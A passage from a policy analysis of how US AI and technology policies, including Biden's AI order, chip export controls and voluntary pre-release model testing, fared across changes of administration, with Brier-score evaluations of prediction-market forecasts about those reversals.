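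This test would have missed the crypto-broker and payment-app rules, because agencies issued both after the 2024 election, so Congress could not have voted on them before then. For late rules, a forecaster would have to rely on weaker signs, such as objections from industry or members of Congress during the comment period.

### What the surviving policies have in common

National security is the most obvious common feature of the policies that survived. Of the 16 policies, eight mainly concern security, and new administrations reversed only one of those in their first year, the app bans. They reversed five of the other eight. If security made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The comparison also depends heavily on the quiet list, where five of the six policies concern security. Among the original ten, new administrations reversed one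 of three security policies and five of seven others, a difference in the same direction but weak evidence.

Security is also too broad a label to explain the TikTok case. Biden agreed with Trump that Chinese apps could threaten Americans' data, but he revoked the bans and kept the order that gave him legal authority to act against such apps. Presidents have a reason to keep an order like this, because they can use the authority for their own purposes, as Biden did with data sales, and would gain little by revoking it.

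The cybersecurity order fits this explanation. Trump mostly kept its instructions on how the government should protect its own systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that his administration abandoned an effort to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government. His 2026 strategy also promises to avoid "costly checklist[s]", whereas Biden's 2023 strategy called for new privacy and cybersecurity laws. Even when both parties want better security, they disagree about how much to require of private companies.

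Five of the six policies that ended in the first year had placed duties or limits on companies in the United States, and the sixth was the set of app bans. The broadband disclosure rule is an exception, because it also binds companies but has lasted. Complying with it costs little, and providers have had little reason to campaign against it. An explanation built after seeing 16 outcomes will fit those outcomes better than later ones, so forecasters should adjust their probabilities only moderately for this pattern.

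Support from both parties probably protects a policy, though the evidence comes mostly from the CHIPS Act, which passed with Republican votes in both chambers. It is clearer that opposition from both parties endangers a policy. At least 17 senators from outside the Republican caucus must have voted against the crypto-broker rule, since Republicans held 53 seats. The payment-app rule had much more Democratic support but was still overturned, because the Congressional Review Act lets a united majority overturn a rule without the other party's votes. Cross-party support helps a rule issued late in an administration only if it includes members of the new majority.

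The CHIPS Act is also the best example of sunk investment. Companies had begun building factories in reliance on its subsidies, and cancelling the program would have threatened those projects. The policies that Congress cancelled in 2025 had created no such commitments. The crypto-broker rule, for instance, would have applied only to sales from 2027 onwards.

Money already spent protects a policy only if reversal would waste it. Internet providers had operated under net neutrality for two and a half years when the FCC repealed it, and they lost nothing, because lifting a ban on blocking websites does not require anyone to dismantle equipment. We cannot use the CHIPS Act to isolate the effect of sunk investment, because the act also passed with votes from both parties and, as a statute, is harder to reverse than an agency rule.

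## What happened to AI policy after the 2020 and 2024 elections

Federal AI policy has been through only two changes of party in the White House. In 2021 Joe Biden kept both of Donald Trump's executive orders on AI. In 2025 Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office, but agencies continued much of the work it had started, sometimes under new names. Several of the sharpest policy changes have come since then, while Trump remained president.

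### Two orders that Biden kept

In February 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research spending and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan the government's role in setting AI standards. In December 2020, a month after losing the election, he signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for agencies' own use of AI and required them to list what they used it for. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the aims of these orders as American leadership in AI and "trustworthy" AI in government.

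Biden cancelled at least 37 of Trump's orders in his first year, but neither of the two on AI. In 2022 Congress wrote into law the 2020 order's requirement that agencies list their AI uses, and Biden's 2023 AI order told each agency's chief AI officer to carry out duties from the 2020 order.

A Democratic president had little reason to cancel either order, because both placed duties on federal agencies and none on companies, and neither had been an issue in the campaign. Agency rules issued in December of a president's last year are at unusual risk of reversal, but the date of the 2020 order mattered less because Biden did not object to what it required agencies to do.

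### Order 14110, part by part

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government and gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and it was one of 78 directives Trump cancelled on January 20, 2025. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, treated the repeal as the fulfillment of a campaign promise.

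Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not settle what would happen to the work agencies had done under it. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review all of that work and have agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The reporting duty ended completely. Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and it covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring developers to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results. The bureau had not finished the rule by the inauguration and never did. Because there was no final rule to cancel, the reversal was practical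 rather than formal.

The AI Safety Institute survived under a different name. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST just after Biden signed the order, to test leading models and write guidance on their risks. The institute had not been created by the order, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Its prospects still looked poor in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (Transformer, *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*, 2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus to national security from the broader social risks that had interested Biden's officials.

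Its main activity then grew. The institute had signed agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let the center test their models for national security risks before release, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* (2026), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A forecast of the institute's fate based on its name or on Vance's speech would probably have been wrong.

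The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued two memoranda under Biden's order, one in March 2024 on how agencies use AI and one that autumn on how they buy it. OMB replaced both in April 2025. The new memorandum on use kept the chief AI officers, the internal governance boards and the published lists of AI uses. It also kept a set of minimum safeguards for the riskiest uses, such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. It merged Biden's two categories of risky uses, those affecting safety and those affecting rights, into one called "high-impact", and dropped requirements to check for discrimination and to let people opt out where practicable. Agencies got a year to put the safeguards in place, which the old memorandum had required by December 2024.

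The memoranda therefore formally reversed the earlier policy but kept most of its substance, much as Clinton did when he replaced Reagan's order on regulatory review. Someone mainly concerned about discrimination by government algorithms would see a larger change, because the requirements addressing it did end.

Trump also could do little about work that agencies had already finished. Wiley notes that, by the Biden administration's account, agencies had met their goals under the order by the end of 2024, apart from a few with deadlines in 2025. They had published their reports and hired their AI staff, and NIST had issued guidance on the risks of generative AI that companies were free to keep using. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did recommend deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. But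 the order consisted largely of one-off tasks, which resemble the land sales and document releases that Lowande and Poznansky classified as hard to undo, and most of them were complete when Trump cancelled the order fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Chip exports and data centers

The AI Diffusion Rule was the largest AI regulation that Biden left behind. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration. The rule created a worldwide licensing system for chips and, according to the bureau's summary, a new export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its main requirements never bound anyone in practice.

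The text then stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Procedure does not explain the delay, because export control rules are exempt from the notice-and-comment process that slows most repeals. BIS used that exemption for another chip rule in January 2026, which took effect on the day of publication. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a draft partial rescission to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. Non-enforcement had probably given the administration most of what it wanted, so it had little reason to hurry.

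GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the Diffusion Rule's legal status in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued on May 12. The Commerce Department told GAO that its press release had only begun a rulemaking and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The release had been inconsistent on this point, since the web version "announced" a rescission and the PDF version "initiated" one. GAO agreed that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Congress could in theory have used the Congressional Review Act against that promise, but Trump would have had to sign the resolution.

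Leaving the unenforced Diffusion Rule on the books also confused exporters about older law. The rule had moved a 2023 license requirement to a different section of the regulations, so companies asked whether the requirement still applied. That June, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the bureau had said it did.

The formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026 removed most of it, including the export classification for model weights. BIS kept the license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a provision that applies American controls to certain foreign-made chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Biden's system would have covered all five countries. The rule still counts as both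 a practical reversal, in May 2025, and a formal one, 22 months after the inauguration, but the administration has rebuilt a small part of it.

Trump left in place the older chip controls, which Biden's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2022 and tightened in 2023 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In January 2026 his administration loosened them for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to sell such chips to China with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. For example, an American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the product's sales to American customers. More advanced chips stayed under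 the presumption of denial.

The November rule then tightened the controls on remote access to chips. Since 2009 BIS had taken the position that renting out computing power over the internet is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips in a third country's data center that it was not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The controls have changed a good deal since 2025, but no one has reversed them, so a yes-or-no question about whether they survived would miss most of what happened.

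Biden signed the AI infrastructure order, Executive Order 14141, on January 14, 2025, to speed up the building of AI data centers, partly by leasing federal land to developers. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, and Frazier suggested this may have been because Trump wanted the industry to grow. He revoked it on July 23, 184 days into his term, in an order on data center permits. The new order also directed agencies to offer federal land, but without Biden's clean energy conditions. This is another formal reversal, since Trump revoked the order but kept its main aim. It also shows that a policy's survival on Inauguration Day is weak evidence that it will last.

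### Counting the reversals of 2025

| Biden-era policy | What Trump's administration did | Kind of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked it on the first day | Formal |
| Reporting rule for large models | Ended the duty to report and never finished the rule | Practical |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed it and narrowed its priorities | Neither |
| Memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | Replaced them in April 2025, keeping much of the structure | Formal |
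| Work finished under Order 14110 | Left most of it in place | Neither |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 | Both |
| Older chip controls | Kept them, loosened some and extended others | Neither |
| Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | Revoked it in July 2025 but kept offering federal land | Formal |

By December 2026 the administration had cancelled the text of four of these eight policies (50%) and stopped the effects of two (25%). Only the Diffusion Rule is in both groups, so the administration had reversed five of the eight in at least one of these ways.

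Some of these labels are debatable. Order 14110 counts only as a formal reversal because its practical consequences appear in the rows for its parts. A reader who considers the end of mandatory reporting the most important change could reasonably label the order a practical reversal too, which would raise that count to three of eight. The labels for the memoranda and the infrastructure order are also judgment calls, because in both cases the administration removed provisions that Democrats valued.

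Five of the eight rows come from a single order, Order 14110, so the rows are not independent cases. If the order and its parts count as one policy, there are four policies, and the administration formally reversed three of them, two within a year of the inauguration. The formal reversal rate is then 75% overall and 50% within the first year. If each row counts separately, the first-year rate is 38% (three of eight).

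Comparing AI with other technology policies requires counting whole policies. Across both changes of party, the six AI policies are Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020, Biden's orders 14110 and 14141, the Diffusion Rule and the older chip controls. New administrations formally reversed two of the six within a year. Adding these six to the ten well-known technology policies counted earlier gives eight reversals among 16 policies, or 50% (95% interval 28% to 72%), compared with 60% for the ten alone. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both lists are biased towards policies that people remember.

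New presidents reversed two of the four AI executive orders, but the confidence interval for that rate is 15% to 85%, which is too wide to be useful. Still, an observer could have predicted fairly well which orders would be reversed. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Order 14110, and nobody had made a similar promise about the two orders that Biden kept. The infrastructure order was harder to predict because it attracted little opposition before Trump cancelled it.

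### Changes of course under the same president

Presidents have often revoked their own executive orders. Trump's second administration has also reversed its own position on AI at least three times, but a table of revoked orders would not include these reversals because they involved licenses, a letter to one company, and a subject the administration had earlier dropped.

The first concerned chips. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need licenses to sell its H20 chip to China, and in July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant them. Policy on China has since loosened with the January 2026 review and tightened with the November rule. One possible reason is that different people were in charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule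 to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which Democrats had just won, but a rule this long would have been in preparation well before the midterms.

#### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump turned federal policy against state AI laws by executive order. Republicans in Congress had tried to bar states from regulating AI, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. A draft of the order leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress tried again. That attempt also failed, and Trump signed the order on December 11, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

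A president cannot cancel state laws, so Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), uses federal agencies to put pressure on states. It creates a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules, and the FTC was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides them. Trump also asked his advisers for a bill to override conflicting state laws, but told them to exempt laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

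Six months after Trump's order, states were regulating AI more, not less, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By July 2026, however, Colorado had repealed its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law the order named, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the law in August 2025, before a draft of the order appeared. The repeal also came without a change in party control, since Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers when the state passed the law in 2024 and when it repealed it.

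The order remains in force in late 2026, and states have not backed down. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026), a review of the year published on November 25, describes the states as still "in motion" and Washington as "taking aim".

#### Voluntary testing after a dropped draft

The most striking change was on testing models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, raised the idea of licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.

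The White House prepared an AI order and invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on May 21. Trump called it off that day, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2 without a ceremony.

Accounts differ on how much Trump had softened the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the dropped version as having stricter requirements. Analysts at CSIS, who compared the new order with a leaked draft, found them largely similar, with model sharing voluntary in both. The main change was that the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days, instead of 90, before the developer released it to other partners. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation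 and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies only one other notable difference, a formal consulting role for the Commerce secretary. Some officials wanted mandatory testing, but Axios reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, insisted on a voluntary scheme.

Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government early access. The section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, under a clause that Sacks and the deputy director of the National Economic Council had pushed for.

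Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". He was partly right. Biden's order had made developers report their safety tests, and sixteen months after revoking it, Trump decided that the government did need to know what the strongest models could do. But Trump's scheme is voluntary and covers only hacking, while Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory and covered several kinds of danger. The link between the two policies was the renamed institute, whose agreements with developers had never stopped.

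Analysts disagree about whether the June order was a turning point. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, calls it a watershed and argues that capable enough models force any government to respond, even one hostile to regulation. The CSIS analysts see mostly an extension of existing practice, with little sign that Mythos had changed the administration's approach. The order's text better supports the CSIS reading, but officials' actions over the following weeks fit Transformer's argument more closely.

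The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or who has access to it.

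#### Export controls on two models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered transfers to foreign citizens anywhere, including Anthropic employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the requirement unprecedented because the government had not previously enforced export controls on AI models or on access to them. Anthropic took the models offline. The order's disclaimer did not block the requirement, because the disclaimer limits only the order's section on testing, and the letter relied on export control law.

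In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce a published rule with general criteria for exports of model weights. Thirteen months later, it was applying stricter controls to one company's products by letter. These controls covered letting people use a model as well as transferring its weights. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

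The controls lasted 18 days. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the letter, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands (statement quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes these company-by-company interventions as a policy without published rules.

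Such a policy would have been hard to forecast even in mid-June. The letter changed no regulation, so the Code of Federal Regulations does not show when it took effect or ended, and historical rates for agency rules can't be used to estimate how long such letters last. Neither Fable nor Mythos has needed an export license since June 30, and the November rule also deleted the general classification for model weights. BIS can still send another letter to any developer without warning or public comment.

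## How well markets and forecasters called the reversals

People on public forecasting sites put probabilities on several of these changes. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain, use real money. Manifold is a similar market that uses play money called mana. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus pool forecasts from volunteers, without trading. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes its community prediction as the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

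Forecasters expected Trump to revoke Executive Order 14110, as he had promised. They did worse on the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued after the campaign, and on the AI Safety Institute, where the answer depended on what "shutdown" meant. But fewer than ten questions have been settled, and most of the surviving probabilities have no exact date.

### Scoring a probability

Nobody can call a single forecast of 89% right or wrong, so researchers score forecasts by how far they were from what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score:

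Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 89% forecast scores (0.89 − 1)² = 0.0121 if the event happens and 0.7921 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but they can be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets resolved No. Someone who gave each of those markets a 26% chance of resolving Yes would have been perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.19, without reading the questions. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration shows whether a reader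 should adjust a stated probability.

### Order 14110

The best-known forecast about AI policy did well. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's AI order before November 2028. It opened on January 19, 2024, and 31 forecasters put the chance at 89%. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.0121, as calculated above.

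The 89% forecast is undated, but it was more likely made after the November 2024 election, when forecasters only had to believe that Trump would keep his promise to revoke the order. Before the election, they also had to allow for a Democratic win. If they thought the race was even and Trump was certain to revoke the order, an 89% forecast would have required a 78% chance that a Democratic president would revoke or materially amend it too. That is possible over four years, but it seems high.

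Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024) opened four days after the election. It paid out if Trump repealed or modified the order before May 1, 2025, and traders put $38,220 into it. The market resolved Yes, but Kalshi's record of it doesn't include past prices, so there is no probability to score.

Named experts were making the same prediction at the time, and Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* collects their public statements. On November 8, 2024, the economist Samuel Hammond said that a day-one repeal was likely. Six days later the law firm Mintz said that Trump would probably repeal most or all of the order, possibly on his first day. In mid-December the lawyer Oliver Roberts predicted a revocation in January, and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that people expected Trump to repeal the order in its current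 form. These experts were right, and those who named a month or a day were more specific than the Metaculus question, which allowed until 2028. None gave a probability, so nobody can compare their accuracy with the crowd's.

A few commentators stopped short of predicting full repeal. The computer scientist James Landay thought the administration would roll back some of the order's guidelines, and the law firm Skadden wrote that Trump "may repeal some or all" of it. One unnamed speaker in the collection could imagine a narrower order but found it very hard to believe that the administration could eliminate it "whole cloth". The administration did revoke the whole order, but the speaker was closer to right about the practical effect, since most of the work that agencies had finished under it stayed in place. The Conference Board, a business research group, also noted this just after the revocation,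 and added that the AI Safety Institute's future was unclear.

The collection dates the unnamed speaker's doubt to January 27, 2025, a week after Trump revoked the order, and a law firm's prediction that he would revoke it "by February" to February 14. Those are probably the dates when someone published or recorded the statements, so a list like this can't show how far ahead each person foresaw the revocation.

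### The reporting duty, the chip rule and the safety institute

Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) asked whether large AI developers would still have to report to the government at the end of 2025. To count as Yes, regulation had to make every company training a model with more than 10^26 operations report its plans, the ownership and security of its model weights, and the results of its red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave). On November 1, 2025, 106 forecasters, including bots, put the chance at 15%. In a separate run of the same question, 43 forecasters put it at 5%. Manifold's copy, *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place*, stood at 12% with 18 traders. No regulation meeting these criteria was in force on December 31, so the answer was No.

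The 15% forecast's score of 0.0225 looks excellent partly because the question was nearly settled when the forecast was made. Trump had ended the reporting duty in January, so a forecaster in November only had to judge whether the government would bring it back within 60 days, and 15% was a high estimate for that. The version with 106 forecasters opened and closed on the same day and gave every forecast equal weight, so it may have been mainly a test of the bots.

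Manifold traders initially failed to predict the reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule. When *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* had six traders and about 480 mana traded, its price implied a 66% chance that the administration would keep the core of the rule through July 2025. The price had fallen to 3% by the time the question had 14 traders and 5,600 mana, almost certainly because the Commerce Department had announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. For an outcome of No, the early price has a Brier score of 0.4356 and the later one 0.0009.

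The 66% forecast was defensible, since the question's description listed arguments on both sides. Industry disliked the rule and Biden had issued it in his last days in office, but its national security purpose still applied. Of the chip controls, only the older ones survived. Only six people traded, using play money, so the 66% is barely a crowd forecast.

The outcome also depended on the question's wording. Any change that materially reduced the rule's "scope or enforcement" counted, and one trader commented that not enforcing the rule at all made the answer a solid No. A question about whether the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations at the end of July would have resolved Yes, because the text stayed there until November 2026.

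Traders on Manifold disagreed about whether the AI Safety Institute had been shut down. The market *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* was originally about whether Trump would shut the institute down. Its creator later changed the question to whether anyone would announce a shutdown in 2025, because it might be hard to tell whether Trump was responsible for a closure. After the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, one trader argued that it had ceased to exist, because its director had left and a different center had replaced it. Others pointed out that the center was still testing models and writing standards.

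A Manifold market with 38 traders put the chance of the institute shutting down at 48%. Comments from that time already discuss the renaming, so traders knew about it and were betting on how the question's creator would interpret it. In January 2026 a moderator resolved the market No because the change looked like a reorganization, and a trader objected that a moderator shouldn't be making a subjective call. The 48% price has a Brier score of 0.23, and would have scored 0.27 had the market resolved Yes. A price that close to even gives little information about AI policy under either ruling.

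### A federal review of AI models

In 2026 Kalshi traders were also betting on whether Trump would introduce a new policy, an order for federal review of AI models before their release. On May 9 the contracts traded at 18 cents for an order before June 1, 38 cents for one before July 1 and 55 cents for one before January 1, 2027, according to Octagon AI (2026), a site that tracks odds. The prices here and in the next few paragraphs are approximate because they come from trackers, not from the exchanges' own records.

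Fan and colleagues show how to read a set of prices like this, which they call a deadline ladder. The price for the last deadline is the chance that the event happens in the period. Dividing an earlier price by that one gives the chance that the event happens by the earlier date, assuming it happens in the period. On May 9, traders saw a 55% chance of an order during 2026. If an order came that year, they saw a 33% chance of it before June 1 and a 69% chance before July 1.

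News moved these prices sharply. The contract for January 2027 rose from 37 to 66 cents on May 5, after reports that the White House was considering an order, and fell to 48 cents the next day. Octagon AI attributes both the rise and the fall partly to the voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which is a good reason to distrust such explanations.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after a signing ceremony scheduled for May 21 was cancelled. Bets on an order by May 31 therefore lost. Polymarket traders had put about $35,000 into a contract with that deadline by May 9, according to Octagon AI.

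The June 2 order did not make bets on the next deadline easy to settle. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026), another tracker, shows that Polymarket's price jumped to 94 cents on the day of the signing and was 60 cents two days later. Struct recorded trades at around 25 cents at about the same time. According to Orrery, a version with a July 31 deadline stood at 59 cents on only about $524 of trading. If traders had agreed that the order counted, all of these contracts would have been worth close to a dollar.

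It was unclear whether the June order counted as "review" under Polymarket's rules, which required an action that created, authorized or directed a federal process "for reviewing or approving the public release" of new models. A process covering only some models could qualify, including one that selected them for cybersecurity reasons, as the June order did, so there was a fair case for Yes.

There was also a fair case for No, because developers did not have to take part. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order imposed no preclearance on new models. The White House said, in a statement O'Brien quotes, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The same case for No applied to Kalshi's contract, which required a presidential action "establishing or directing" a federal review process before public release.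 Voluntary participation is the most likely reason a contract of this kind would stay open after June 2.

A related Metaculus question, which Manifold copied as *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, avoided the ambiguity. The measure had to impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company, so a voluntary scheme could not count. Manifold's version stood at 26% in May 2026, with 34 traders. One automated account had raised its estimate from 12% to 45% after the White House said it was studying a system to vet models before release. The account was right that an order was more likely, but the one Trump signed would not have satisfied the question.

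### Net neutrality

Few forecasts of technology policy exist from earlier changes of party. According to the digital rights group EFF, the departing FCC chairman, Tom Wheeler, warned in January 2017 that net neutrality was in serious danger and said press reports suggested the new commission would make an ideological choice. He gave no probability, but the commission repealed the net neutrality rules within the year.

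In June 2017, Good Judgment Open asked its forecasters *Before 1 January 2018, will the FCC cease to regulate broadband service* (2017), and 172 people made 605 forecasts. The FCC voted along party lines that December to repeal its net neutrality rules, as Fortune's *Federal Communications Commission Repeals Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) reported, but the repeal took effect only in June 2018, so the question resolved No. The crowd's final forecast of a 0% chance of Yes earned a perfect score.

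That score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because by the last day anyone could see that the old rules were still in force. A forecaster who in June gave repeal a 90% chance by the end of the year would have scored 0.81, despite understanding the politics. The question depended on when the repeal took effect, and the deadline fell after the decision but before that date.

In May 2018, senators who wanted to keep the 2015 net neutrality rules forced a vote to undo their repeal. Metaculus' *Will the US Senate vote to keep net neutrality* (2018) was open for only six days, and its 47 forecasters gave the vote a 55% chance of succeeding. The vote succeeded, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.20. The repeal still stayed in place.

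Before the FCC restored net neutrality rules in 2024, the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, predicted that such rules probably would not survive the Supreme Court because Congress must clearly authorize major agency decisions. The Sixth Circuit struck the rules down on a different ground. Comparable public forecasts are hard to find for Biden's 2021 reversals, such as ending the TikTok and WeChat bans.

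### Comparing forecasts made at different times

The table leaves out the Senate vote because it was not a reversal of policy by a new administration. For the reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule, the table gives the outcome that follows from the question's terms and what the government did.

| Question | Platform | People or money | Date | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
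| Order 14110 revoked or materially amended before November 2028 | Metaculus | 31 forecasters | Undated | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |
| Order 14110 repealed or modified before May 2025 | Kalshi | $38,220 | No past price | None | Yes | None |
| Reporting duty in place at the end of 2025 | Metaculus | 106 forecasters, bots included | November 1, 2025 | 15% | No | 0.023 |
| The same | Metaculus | 43 forecasters | Undated | 5% | No | 0.003 |
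| The same | Manifold copy | 18 traders | Undated | 12% | No | 0.014 |
| Core of the Diffusion Rule kept through July 2025 | Manifold | 6 traders | Early 2025 | 66% | No | 0.436 |
| The same | Manifold | 14 traders | Probably after May 13, 2025 | 3% | No | 0.001 |
| Safety institute's shutdown announced in 2025 | Manifold | 38 traders | After the June 2025 renaming | 48% | No | 0.230 |
| Federal review of AI models before January 2027 | Kalshi, from a tracker | Not given | May 9, 2026 | 55% | Depends on "review" | None |
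| Federal review of AI models by June 30, 2026 | Polymarket, from a tracker | About $62,000 | June 4, 2026 | 60% | Depends on "review" | None |
| FCC stops regulating broadband as a common carrier before 2018 | Good Judgment Open | 172 forecasters | At the close | 0% | No | 0.000 |

A fair comparison would use probabilities from the same number of days before each deadline, such as 90, or from the same date, such as the day after the election. Prices move towards the outcome as it becomes clearer, so a forecast made a week before the deadline should be more accurate than one made six months before, even if the forecasters are no better. The table doesn't allow this comparison because, among the settled questions, only the 15% forecast about the reporting duty has an exact date well ahead of the deadline.

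The average score for the four AI policies with a scored forecast depends heavily on which day's price is used for the Diffusion Rule. It is 0.175 with the early price and 0.066 with the later one, taking 15% as the forecast for the reporting duty. A forecaster who gave each policy a 60% chance of reversal, the first-year rate for the well-known technology policies counted earlier, would have scored 0.21. These crowds therefore did slightly better than a simple historical rate with the early price and much better with the later one.

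Four questions are too few to show that a forecaster is skilled. A forecaster whose 90% predictions come true 90% of the time would get four in a row right 66% of the time, but one whose 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time would still do so 41% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take around 70 independent questions.

These questions were also linked, because all four depended on Trump winning in 2024 and then on decisions by the same few officials. A forecaster who assumed that Trump would reverse everything Biden had done on AI would have been right about three of the four. Those three correct answers would reflect a single judgment about one administration, which might not hold for the next. The record does show, more narrowly, that a crowd easily forecast a reversal that a candidate had publicly promised and could carry out alone.

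### How accurate political markets are in general

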